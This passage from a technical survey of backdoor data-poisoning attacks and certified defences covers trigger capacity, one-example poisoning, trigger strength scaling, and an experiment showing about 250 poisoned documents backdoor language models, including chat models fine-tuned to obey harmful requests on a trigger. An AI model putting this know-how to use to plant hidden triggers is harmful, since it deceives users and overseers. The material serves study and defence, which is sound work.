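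Ignoring constants, an adversary who wants a 90 percent success rate with δ = 5 percent needs to plant (100 + 3)/0.1 = 1,030 examples when the hypothesis class has VC dimension 100. That is about a tenth of a training set with 10,000 honest examples, but only 0.0001 percent of one with a billion. If the capacity is k, the adversary can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. Each needs only slightly more examples than a backdoor planted alone.

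A linear filter shows why honest data do not weaken the attack. Suppose the trigger sets a second coordinate to 1, and this coordinate is 0 in all honest mail. Honest messages have fixed the weight on the first coordinate at 1, so the score of an unmarked message is its first coordinate. They place no constraint on the second weight, however many there are. To label a marked spam message "not spam", the filter needs a second weight low enough to cancel the message's first coordinate. If the filter fits b planted messages, the second weight cancels the largest first coordinate among them. A new marked message is then caught only if its first coordinate is larger than all b of theirs, which has a probability of at most 1/(b + 1). With 99 planted messages, the attack success rate is at least 99 percent on average.

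This argument requires a learner that fits every example, which a partition-and-vote learner need not do. As the number of its submodels grows, an adversary with a fixed b can reach only a shrinking share of them. Manoj and Blum also describe a linear learner that can detect the attack. Suppose a margin γ separates the honest classes from the boundary, and triggers move inputs by at most γ. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every spam message a score of at least 1 and everything else a score of at most −1. If it fitted both a spam message and its marked copy, their scores would differ by at least 2 over a distance of at most γ, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. With enough honest and planted examples, the learner therefore cannot reach zero error, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

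### Where spare capacity comes from

Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the data do not use every dimension. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is at least d − s if the inputs have d coordinates, D produces only inputs in an s-dimensional subspace, and the adversary may add any vector as a trigger. Suppose that 100 of the 784 pixels are black in every real image and a classifier's scores on real images lie between −5 and 5. Giving one of these black pixels a weight of −10 changes no score on a real image, but turning that pixel white then makes any score negative. A weight of 10 would make any score positive instead. The classifier can set each of the 100 weights separately, so the capacity is at least 100. In the digit experiment of Gu and colleagues, the corner pixel was an unused dimension of this kind.

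The adversary can add a random vector without knowing which directions the data leave unused. In d dimensions, a random unit vector's component within the data's s-dimensional subspace has length about √(s/d), which is 0.1 when s = 100 and d = 10,000. Nearly all of the vector then lies in unused directions, and adding it changes no true label if the margin γ is larger than the length of this component. Manoj and Blum's theorem requires d to be at least of order s · ln(s/δ)/γ².

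Spare capacity can also exist when honest data fill the whole input space. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label changes c times as the score increases. If the learner may use rules with up to K changes, the capacity is at least (K − c)/2, rounded down, because flipping the label of one isolated score takes two changes. For example, if the true rule has one cut-off and the learner allows seven changes, the adversary can choose the labels of at least three scores.

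This example depends on each exact score having probability zero. If a computer stores scores to six decimal places, each possible score has a probability of about one in a million. A classifier that agrees with f with probability 1 must then agree with it on every score, so the capacity falls to zero for every class H. In practice the change hardly matters to an adversary attacking a training set of 10,000 examples, so zero capacity does not by itself rule out a backdoor in practice.

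### What zero capacity rules out

Manoj and Blum prove in their second theorem that no attack can meet the conditions of Problem 2 if the capacity relative to the allowed triggers is zero. Let X be the set of marked inputs. If X has positive probability under D, a large enough training set contains correctly labeled honest examples from X, and a classifier that fits them cannot give the wrong label to nearly all of X. If X has probability zero, a fully successful attack would need some h in H that gives X the label t and agrees with f elsewhere. Since f gives X the other label, H could label X either way, and the capacity would be at least 1.

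The theorem is about attacks that fit perfectly and keep working however large the honest training set becomes, but other attacks can still do damage. In the earlier example, the trigger sets a spam message's score to 0.3. If one real message in a million is spam with a score between 0 and 0.3, a filter with its cut-off at 0.3 is wrong on those messages, so the capacity is zero. But 10,000 honest training messages have about a 99 percent chance of including none of them, in which case a single planted message is enough to move the cut-off to 0.3 or above.

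With 100 million honest messages, about 100 fall in that range, and no threshold fits both them and the planted messages, so ERM returns the threshold with the fewest mistakes. If the adversary plants 200 messages with a score of 0.3 and the label "not spam", a cut-off of 0.3 makes about 100 mistakes, while any lower cut-off makes at least 200. The learner therefore lets all marked spam through, even though the planted messages make up just 0.0002 percent of the training set. This attack does not meet the requirements of Problem 2, because the training error is positive and the adversary has to plant more messages as m grows.

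### One problem under two definitions

For half-spaces, the two definitions of a backdoor attack can lead to opposite conclusions. Let inputs be uniformly distributed in the n-dimensional unit ball, and let H contain the half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre.

No attack meets the conditions of Problem 2 here. Two different planes through the centre leave wedges between them, and each wedge has positive volume and so positive probability. No other half-space therefore agrees with f on almost all inputs, so the capacity is zero for every set of triggers. Manoj and Blum prove the same result for any closed and bounded convex body, as long as D gives positive probability to every small ball inside it and the input space excludes the true boundary. The uniform distribution on a ball also satisfies their other assumptions, since f belongs to H and each label has probability one half.

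Yet under hybrid attacks, no learner can succeed on this problem. The impossibility theorem of Diochnos and colleagues assumes a concentrated distribution and pairs of rules that disagree on an arbitrarily small region. They count the uniform distribution on a ball as concentrated once distances are rescaled, and note that two half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the centre can disagree on any fraction of the ball. Removing the true boundary makes no difference because the boundary has probability zero.

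| | Fixed trigger (Problem 2) | Hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the training set | Inserts marked examples with false labels | Deletes honest examples |
| Number of changes as m grows | Fixed | Grows in proportion to m |
| Change to the test input | One trigger, chosen before training | Chosen for each input after training |
| True label of the altered input | Same as the original | May differ from the original |
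| Outcome for the uniform ball | No attack succeeds | No learner succeeds |

Insertion fails because a planted example lies among honest ones. To fit its false label, the learner has to tilt the plane, and the tilted plane misclassifies a wedge of the ball. A large enough training set contains honest examples from that wedge, so the tilted plane does not fit the training set. Deletion removes those examples, so the true plane and the tilted one both fit the remaining data.

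The learner may still return the true plane after deletion alone, because the theorem guarantees failure only for some true rule in H. An evader who sees the trained classifier can find its errors, whereas an adversary with a fixed trigger must guess where they will be.

An adversary who can both delete and insert examples can remove the honest ones in the wedge and insert marked ones there whose true label is A but which it labels B. The tilted plane fits this training set perfectly, while the true plane does not. The trigger can be a rule, fixed before training, that moves each A input to the nearest point of the wedge whose true label is A. In 10,000 dimensions, moves of about 3 percent of the radius are enough for 99 percent of A inputs. Zero capacity therefore protects against the insertions in Problem 2, but not against all backdoor attacks with a fixed trigger.

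### A single poisoned example

Manoj and Blum's bound on b covers every learner that fits its data perfectly, including one that picks the perfect fit least helpful to the adversary. If the adversary knows the training algorithm and can plant a very large input, one poisoned example may be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an adversary who knows none of the honest examples.

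Their linear classifier gives x the score ⟨w, x⟩ and minimizes

½‖w‖² + C · (the sum of max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) over the training set),

where each label y is 1 or −1. The adversary plants one input ℓu with the label 1, where u is a random direction and ℓ is its length. Honest inputs have length at most R, and τ is a bound on the cosine of the angle between u and any honest input. In high dimensions, τ is small because random directions are nearly perpendicular to most others.

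At the minimum, w is C times the sum of y·x over the examples that the classifier has not yet fitted with a score of 1 on the correct side. If the planted example were one of these, it would contribute Cℓ² to its own score. Each honest example could lower that score by at most CτRℓ. With m honest examples, the score would be at least C(ℓ² − mτRℓ), which is 1 or more once

ℓ > ½ · (mτR + √(m²τ²R² + 4/C)).

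This contradicts the assumption that the score was below 1, so the learner must fit the planted example. If every honest input has a score between −B and B, adding B times the planted vector to any honest input raises its score to at least 0 and gives it the adversary's label.

If the attacker plants only one example, the length it needs grows with the training set. For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, R = 1 and C = 1, a training set of 10,000 honest examples satisfies τ = 0.05 with high probability, and the planted input has to be about 500 times as long as the longest honest one. For a million examples, τ = 0.06 is safe and the factor is about 60,000. The trigger at test time is B times as long as the planted input. Checking the length of the inputs would expose such an attack, and an image format that limits brightness would make it impossible. Peinemann and colleagues do not analyze detection,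 but they report that on seven standard datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a collection of emails, attacks succeeded every time with planted inputs much shorter than the worst-case bound requires.

If the adversary knows a direction that honest data never use, τ is zero and the condition becomes ℓ > 1/√C, regardless of training set size. The learned weights then split into two perpendicular parts, one that fits the honest data and one that fits the planted example. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned classifier gives exactly the same outputs as one trained without the planted example.

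The result for neural networks needs more assumptions. The network has ReLU activations and no bias terms, its layers are wide enough for the data, and training changes each layer's initial random weights only by a limited amount. The learner minimizes squared error by gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, if the planted input x_p has a large enough norm, its output f(x_p) is eventually at least 1 − φ, for a chosen φ below 1.

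The trigger adds α copies of x_p to the test input. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so

f(x + αx_p) = α · f(x_p + x/α).

For large α, x/α is tiny and the output stays close to α · f(x_p), which is positive. If, near x_p, the output changes by at most K times the distance moved, then α = KR/(1 − φ) is large enough, provided that x/α stays within the region where this bound holds. With K = 4, R = 1 and φ = 0.2, α is 5.

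### Stronger triggers in training

In these attacks, the adversary could make the test-time trigger as large as necessary. A sticker on a stop sign, by contrast, has a limited size, but the adversary can still use a more conspicuous mark in the training images. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can weaken the attack.

They study linear classifiers on two bell-shaped clusters of inputs, where the number of coordinates grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The adversary changes a fraction φ of the training set by adding a trigger αv, where v has length 1, and giving the example the wrong label. At test time the trigger has a fixed strength. For squared error, and for a direction v unrelated to the difference between the classes, the learned weight along v is proportional to

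α / (1 + (α/α*)²).

This weight rises until α reaches α* and then falls, because a stronger mark in training lets the learner fit the planted examples with a smaller weight. For example, if the training mark has strength 10, a weight of 0.1 is enough to change a score by 1, but with that weight a test mark of strength 0.5 changes the score by only 0.05. When φ is small, α* is roughly proportional to 1/√φ, so with a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the best training mark is ten times as strong.

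Accuracy on clean inputs also rises with α. Faintly marked examples look like clean ones with wrong labels and disturb the boundary between the classes, while strongly marked examples are easy to fit separately. Flynn and colleagues attribute the gain to noise from having few examples per coordinate, which an analysis that assumes unlimited data would miss. Beyond α*, a stronger training trigger therefore both weakens the attack and improves clean accuracy.

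They found the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes with 5 percent of the data poisoned. As the 2 × 2 pixel trigger used in training got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then declined.

### Fewer examples, stronger triggers

If the adversary uses the same trigger strength α in training and at test time, a stronger trigger no longer weakens the attack. The change in a marked input's score is α times the learned weight. This product is proportional to α²/(1 + (α/α*)²), so it rises with α and then levels off, reaching half its maximum at α = α*.

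Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how strong such a trigger has to be when the adversary poisons a small fraction π of one class. They compare a linear classifier with a single quadratic neuron, whose score is

⟨w, x⟩ + (β/2) · ⟨u, x⟩² + c.

Both models minimize squared error on two bell-shaped clusters, and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. The neuron can learn a feature by turning the direction u towards the trigger.

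In the linear model, the planted examples create a weight proportional to πα along the trigger. Marking a test input moves it by α in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the attack equally successful as π shrinks, α has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/2). In the quadratic neuron, the planted examples create a curvature β proportional to πα², and the squared term for a marked input contributes another factor of α². The score therefore changes in proportion to πα⁴, and α has to grow only in proportion to π^(−1/4).

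With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must therefore be 10 times stronger without feature learning and about 3.2 times stronger with it. The table uses the limiting formulas to calculate the trigger strength needed for a 90 percent attack success rate when each class centre lies 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary. Trigger strength is measured in standard deviations of honest inputs along the trigger direction.

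| Poisoned fraction π of the class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

Clean accuracy stays at about 93 percent in both cases, because the poisoning changes it only by order π². For small π, attack success in this example cannot exceed 98.5 percent, however strong the trigger, and feature learning does not raise that limit.

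A change of fixed size spans more standard deviations along a direction in which honest inputs vary little. Flynn and colleagues likewise find that the direction of least variance is the most effective. Seddik and Seddik say that high-variance directions require less of the adversary, but their formula implies the opposite.

The quarter-power law assumes that u points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60 and 95 percent of the maximum. The quadratic route becomes the more efficient one once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, so much less overlap is enough when poisoning is rare. For example, the threshold is 10 percent of the maximum when π is 0.01 percent.

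In tests of the formulas on simulated data, including clusters fitted to three image collections, with π between 1 and 36 percent, the fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On clusters fitted to the digits 3 and 8, with π at 1 percent and the same trigger, attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time with feature learning and 15 percent without it. Attacks on neural networks also needed weaker triggers when the networks learned features than when training left their features nearly fixed.

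### Poisoned documents in language models

Seddik and Seddik present their theory as an explanation of an experiment in which the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly depended on the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

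The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

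In further experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the proportion of poisoned data directly. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 percent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack took more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps. The researchers also fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

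The quarter-power law does not predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. If b stays fixed while the training set grows 100-fold, π falls 100-fold and the trigger must still become about 3.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. Manoj and Blum's theorem gives a constant number for a learner that fits every example perfectly, which is not how language models learn from their training text. Each theory explains part of the result, but neither models the training of a language model.

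A budget stated as a fraction can therefore overstate or understate this threat. Earlier experiments assumed an adversary who controls 0.1 percent of the training text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this would be about 155,000 documents of the average planted length, about 600 times what the attack needed. A defence tested against a budget of 0.001 percent would cover the 250 documents used to attack that model, but not the same 250 documents planted in the training data of the 600-million-parameter model.

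In the notation used here, b = 250 is a budget that becomes a vanishing fraction of m, and partition and vote works in principle against such budgets. In practice, the defence leaves each submodel with little training data. To guarantee that 250 inserted documents cannot change the outcome, the learner needs at least 501 submodels that all agree. For the largest dataset in the experiment, each submodel would train on about 0.5 billion of the 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what the 600-million-parameter model was normally trained on.

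Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex backdoors would need more documents as models grow. Further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

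## Certificates that a prediction survives both changes

Partition and vote certifies a prediction against changes to the training set. A backdoor attack also changes the test input, so a full certificate has to prove that

L(S')(x') = L(S)(x) for every S' in A_b(S) and every x' in B_r(x).

Researchers have tried to prove that a prediction survives both changes by adding random noise to the training data, by combining voting with evasion certificates, and by bounding all the classifiers that training could produce. These methods cover different sets A_b(S) and B_r(x), and some published certificates cover only part of the attack.

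### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against evasion. A classifier labels many noisy copies of a test input, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the vote only slightly. In *RAB*, Weber and colleagues apply the same idea to the training set. Their learner makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input in every copy, and trains one classifier on each copy. The prediction is the majority label among these classifiers.

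Suppose a classifier trained in this way gives the marked test input x' the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The marks in the training set, with shifts d_1, ..., d_m, cannot have changed the prediction if

√(‖d_1‖² + ... + ‖d_m‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as before.

To derive this bound, we can treat the whole training set as a single point in a space with one coordinate for every pixel of every image. The noise forms a bell-shaped cloud around that point, and p_A is the share of the cloud where training leads to the label A. Removing the marks moves the cloud by a distance R. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, A's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ), and another label's share can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ).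 A is still the prediction if the first number is larger than the second, which gives the formula. Weber and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified if all we know about the learner is p_A and p_B.

For example, if σ is 0.5, p_A is 90 percent and p_B is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the adversary puts the same trigger on b training images, the combined shift is √b times the trigger's length, so the trigger must be shorter than 0.64/√b. The certificate covers a trigger of length 0.1 on up to 41 images. Turning one black pixel white is a trigger of length 1, which is too long even on one image.

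The formula does not include the trigger's size on the test input, because the learner measures p_A and p_B at the marked input x'. The test trigger can therefore be any size. However, the guarantee does not cover false labels or a change of prediction between x and x'.

The learner can also cover a change from x to x' by adding noise to the test input, which the general theorem of Weber and colleagues allows. If σ is the same everywhere, the test trigger adds the term ‖x' − x‖² under the square root. In the example, with a trigger of length 0.1 on the test input, the certificate would cover 40 marked training images instead of 41.

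For neural networks, the learner has to estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of votes. Weber and colleagues allow a 0.1 percent chance of error in these estimates. If all 1,000 networks vote for A, they can conclude only that p_A is at least about 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.23, however robust the learner really is. The next table gives their results for a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1. ImageNette is a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

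| Data | Networks trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Accuracy on marked images, smoothed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The last two columns count only marked images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinarily trained network, so ordinary training would score zero. The networks started from pretrained weights and were then trained on a small part of each dataset, about 60 digits for MNIST. The certificates cover changes to these training images but not to the pretraining data.

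Weber and colleagues also add a fixed noise vector to the test input for each network, because a network trained only on noisy images performs poorly on clean ones. Without this step, certified accuracy on ImageNette at small radii fell from about 80 to about 20 percent. They argue that smoothing therefore certifies little when applied directly, as Binghui Wang and others proposed in 2020.

A nearest-neighbour learner removes the need to train many networks, because an algorithm can calculate its vote probabilities exactly. On 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, certified accuracy was 36.4 percent for a trigger that changed one number. On MNIST it was only 0.8 percent, because the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how alike two digits are.

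### Voting with evasion certificates

An evasion certificate for a single network often works by bounding the outputs of each layer in turn over all inputs in B_r(x). Suppose a unit's two inputs each lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If the unit doubles the first and subtracts the second, its output lies between 0.7 and 1.3. This interval then bounds an input to the next layer. If the lower bound on the predicted label's final score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no x' in B_r(x) can change the prediction.

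In *PECAN*, Zhang and colleagues add such certificates to partition and vote:

1. Divide the training set into k parts by hashing, and train one network on each part.
2. For a test input x, collect a vote from each network and try to prove that the vote stays the same throughout B_r(x).
3. Assume that the adversary controls every vote without such a proof.

Let n_A be the number of proved votes for the winner, n_B the number of proved votes for the runner-up, and u the number of votes without a proof. If ties go to the runner-up, the prediction survives

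(n_A − n_B − u − 1)/2, rounded down,

insertions or deletions, combined with any allowed change to the test input. If n_A − n_B − u − 1 is negative, there is no certificate.

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 submodels voted for A and 30 for B, and the prediction survived 19 insertions or deletions. Suppose only 58 of the 70 votes for A have evasion proofs. The trigger might switch the other 12 to B, giving B 42 votes. Each insertion or deletion can move one more vote from A to B. After seven changes A still leads by 51 to 49, but an eighth could produce a tie, so the certificate is 7. If only 50 votes for A had proofs, the trigger alone could produce a tie, and there would be no certificate even for an unpoisoned training set.

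The nearest-neighbour example showed that separate safety margins for poisoning and evasion do not guarantee joint robustness, but here the two proofs combine because they apply to the same submodel. If the adversary has not changed a submodel's part of the training set, the evasion proof still holds for that submodel, which therefore gives the same vote on every x' in B_r(x).

The set A_b(S) contains every training set within b insertions and deletions of S. B_r(x) can be any norm ball the evasion certifier can handle. In the main experiments, the adversary could change one feature of each input, such as a pixel, by any amount. On one GPU, training took 10.5 hours for 3,000 small networks on MNIST and 0.6 hours for 50 or 100 on CIFAR-10. The same networks can then certify any number of test inputs, with a simple count for each.

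*BagFlip*, an earlier method by the same group, trains networks on random samples of the training set in which some features have been randomly changed. Its certificates hold with high probability instead of certainty, and preparing the table used to calculate them on MNIST took eight hours. With 3,000 submodels, PECAN had the higher certified accuracy on MNIST when the adversary modified up to 0.63 percent of the training set, or about 380 images. Between 0.98 and 1.63 percent, BagFlip still certified some predictions, while PECAN certified none. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to PECAN counting a modified example as two changes, while BagFlip counts it as one.

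On CIFAR-10 and a malware dataset, PECAN did much better than BagFlip at every budget tested, because BagFlip's noise made the data too hard to learn from. But PECAN's certificates for photographs are still small. With 100 submodels, even when all of them agree and every proof succeeds, the prediction is certified to survive only 24 replacements in a training set of 50,000.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against the malware attack mentioned earlier. The attacker altered three features in 0.1 percent of the 600,000 training programs. The table shows what happened to the altered malware. A defence with certificates abstains when it cannot certify its prediction.

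| Defence | Certified against | Passed as harmless | Detected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 66.4% | 33.6% | n/a |
| Partition and vote | Poisoning | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| Evasion certificate for one network | Evasion | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| PECAN | Both | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

PECAN abstains so often because a certificate at this budget requires about 2,700 of the 3,000 submodels to vote for the same label and have an evasion proof. The threshold is this high because modifying 0.1 percent of the training set means 600 replacements, or 1,200 insertions and deletions. The detector also abstained on 41 percent of harmless programs. The certificates are consistent with the 1.2 percent of malware that passed, since a cleanly trained detector misses some malware too.

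If a trigger always uses the same few features, the learner can divide the features, rather than the examples, among submodels. When eight submodels each see different features, a three-feature trigger can affect at most three of them, however many training examples contain it. Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with a method of this kind by Hammoudeh and Lowd, which detected 34.3 percent of the altered malware and passed 0.7 percent. When the attack used three different triggers, with nine features in all, that method detected 13.1 percent and PECAN detected 27.0 percent. Dividing the features also does not protect against false labels or inserted examples.

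The evasion certifier limits which networks PECAN can use. Zhang and colleagues used networks with four fully connected layers for the one-feature trigger because their certifier failed more often on deeper networks. With a stronger certifier and 100 standard image networks, certifying one small photograph took 42 minutes.

### Bounding the training process

The methods so far train many models. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead train one model and calculate how far an adversary could have moved its parameters. A neural network learns by gradient descent. It starts from some initial parameters θ, then repeatedly takes a batch of training examples and subtracts α times the batch's average gradient, where α is the learning rate. The method replaces each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could have:

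1. Start with the exact initial parameters, so that each interval has zero width.
2. For each example in the batch, find the smallest and largest gradient that any parameters in the current intervals could produce.
3. Widen the average gradient to allow for the worst changes to b examples.
4. Subtract the largest possible gradient step from each lower bound and the smallest from each upper bound, then move on to the next batch.

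At the end of training, the intervals form a box Θ that contains the parameters of L(S') for every S' in A_b(S). To certify a prediction against a backdoor, the method follows both Θ and B_r(x) through the network, in the same way that an evasion certificate follows B_r(x). If the true label has the highest score for all parameters in Θ and all inputs in B_r(x), no allowed pair (S', x') causes an error.

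The method has separate versions for an adversary who deletes b training examples, replaces b examples with anything, or changes b inputs and their labels by limited amounts. For replacements, the learner must cap the size of each example's gradient, since one extreme input could otherwise move the parameters any distance. All versions assume that the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings are fixed. The calculation usually adds less time than a second training run.

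The intervals become too wide because the method treats quantities that depend on each other as if they were independent. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, every remaining label is 1, and the loss is (θ − 1)², so the gradient is 2(θ − 1). Earlier poisoning has left θ somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 0.1. One unpoisoned step takes 0.4 to 0.52 and 0.6 to 0.68, so the true range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. But the method combines the lower bound 0.4 with the smallest possible upward step, 0.08, and the upper bound 0.6 with the largest, 0.12. This gives an interval from 0.48 to 0.72, with width 0.24. After ten steps, the true range is about a tenth of its original width, while the calculated interval is about six times as wide as at the start.

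Step 3 adds further slack because it chooses the worst b examples separately for each parameter, although a real adversary must choose the same b examples for all of them. It also lets the adversary use its whole budget again in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often need large batches or few passes through the data.

Mixed-integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, can keep track of these dependencies. For example, a variable can be 1 if the adversary changes example i and 0 otherwise. Sosnin and colleagues compared several ways to bound the ten parameters of a model trained on 128 points in 14 batches, when the adversary could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals.

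| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole training run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program for each batch separately | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program for the whole training run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

An exact calculation for each batch helps much less than one for the whole run, because the method still discards the dependencies between parameters after each batch.

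Researchers have applied the interval method to larger models, but mostly by bounding only part of their training. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small image network to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans using three kinds of scan, then retrained only its last layer on data that included possibly poisoned scans of a fourth kind. In the backdoor version, the adversary could change pixels by the same amount in training and at test time. Even without poisoning, changes of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy on altered scans below 50 percent. In another test, they retrained several of the final layers of a larger network that predicts steering angles, but the certificates covered only changes to the training labels.

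When the adversary could only flip labels on MNIST, partition and vote gave stronger guarantees than the interval method at every budget tested. But it needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) combines the data changes, the training run and the final test into a single optimization problem. The solver searches for more damaging attacks while proving lower limits on the damage any attack could do. The certificate is exact when the worst attack found does as much damage as the limit allows. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid but looser certificate.

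All the experiments used models with a single linear layer. On 100 points in two classes, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when the adversary could flip at most five labels, which already allows about 79 million poisoned training sets. On the same small problems, the earlier interval-type methods certified no predictions. The program could also treat the adversary's changes to a test input as unknowns, which would give an exact backdoor certificate, but the experiments covered only attacks on the training set.

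### Fine-tuned language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt partition and vote to language models, which have far more possible output sequences than an image dataset has labels. Each submodel learns from one part of the fine-tuning data, and the submodels vote on every token. The adversary may make b insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data but cannot alter the prompt, so these certificates cover the case r = 0.

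Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties. An output is stable if no allowed poisoning can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no allowed poisoning can produce a particular harmful output instead. Validity is often more useful. When a user asks how to clean a kitchen surface, for example, poisoning that rewords the answer does no harm as long as it doesn't make the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

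The two certificates can differ widely for the same vote. Suppose 100 submodels vote on the next token, with 40 votes for "water", 35 for "soap", 20 for "vinegar" and 5 for "ammonia". Changing three votes could make "soap" the winner, so the token is stable only up to two changes. To make "ammonia" win outright, the adversary must take votes from both "water" and "soap". Changing 23 votes could make the counts 26, 26, 20 and 28, but changing 22 is not enough.

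In longer outputs, each token depends on the ones before it. The whole output is stable if every token is stable given the original text before it, because the first token to change would follow unchanged text. An adversary must produce every token of a harmful phrase, so showing that it cannot produce one of them rules out the phrase.

In experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's calls to software tools would remain valid when an adversary changed up to 0.5 percent of the data. For models fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers, they certified that the first eight tokens would not change. Models fine-tuned on example answers had stronger certificates. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, partitioning and voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. The main drawback is that the model is slower to use, because every submodel has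 to run for every token. Fine-tuning only part of each submodel reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees.

### One prediction and the whole distribution

A learnability theorem applies before anyone has collected data, and it covers every distribution and true rule the problem allows. A certificate applies to one prediction after training. A certification method may fail to find certificates for most inputs without violating its guarantee, and it may also certify a wrong label.

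Certified accuracy turns individual certificates into a statement about the distribution D, but only for one training set. If a learner trained on S has correct, jointly certified predictions on 60 percent of inputs, its targeted, hybrid and fixed-trigger risks on S are each at most 40 percent. A certificate is stronger than some learnability theorems in that it holds even when the adversary knows x before changing S.

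The impossibility theorem for hybrid attacks is consistent with these certificates because, under its assumptions, most predictions have no certificate at the relevant radii. For example, if inputs are standard normal and a classifier gives each of two labels to at least 1 percent of them, the isoperimetric inequality implies that about 99 percent of inputs are within 4.7 of an input with the other label. No method can certify more than about 1 percent of predictions at that radius, however the learner trains.

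A learnability theorem for both changes follows from the design of PECAN if the problem is learnable under evasion attacks and b grows more slowly than m. Gao and colleagues' counting argument for targeted poisoning still works if a submodel's vote counts as wrong whenever the submodel errs anywhere in B_r(x). With enough data, most submodels are then correct throughout B_r(x) for most inputs x, and the adversary can affect only a small share of the submodels. To issue certificates, the learner also needs a certifier that can prove the submodels robust to evasion.

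### Certified sizes and real triggers

Many real attacks use larger triggers or more poisoned examples than these certificates allow. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiment, the adversary marked about 6,000 images with a white pixel. Each mark has length 1, so the combined shift is about √6,000, or 77. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the smoothing method certifies a combined shift of at most 1.23, which covers only one such image.

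PECAN's one-feature certificate covers a white pixel of any brightness at test time. The number of poisoned images is the difficulty, because the certificate covers at most 1,499 insertions, even if all 3,000 submodels agree and have evasion proofs.

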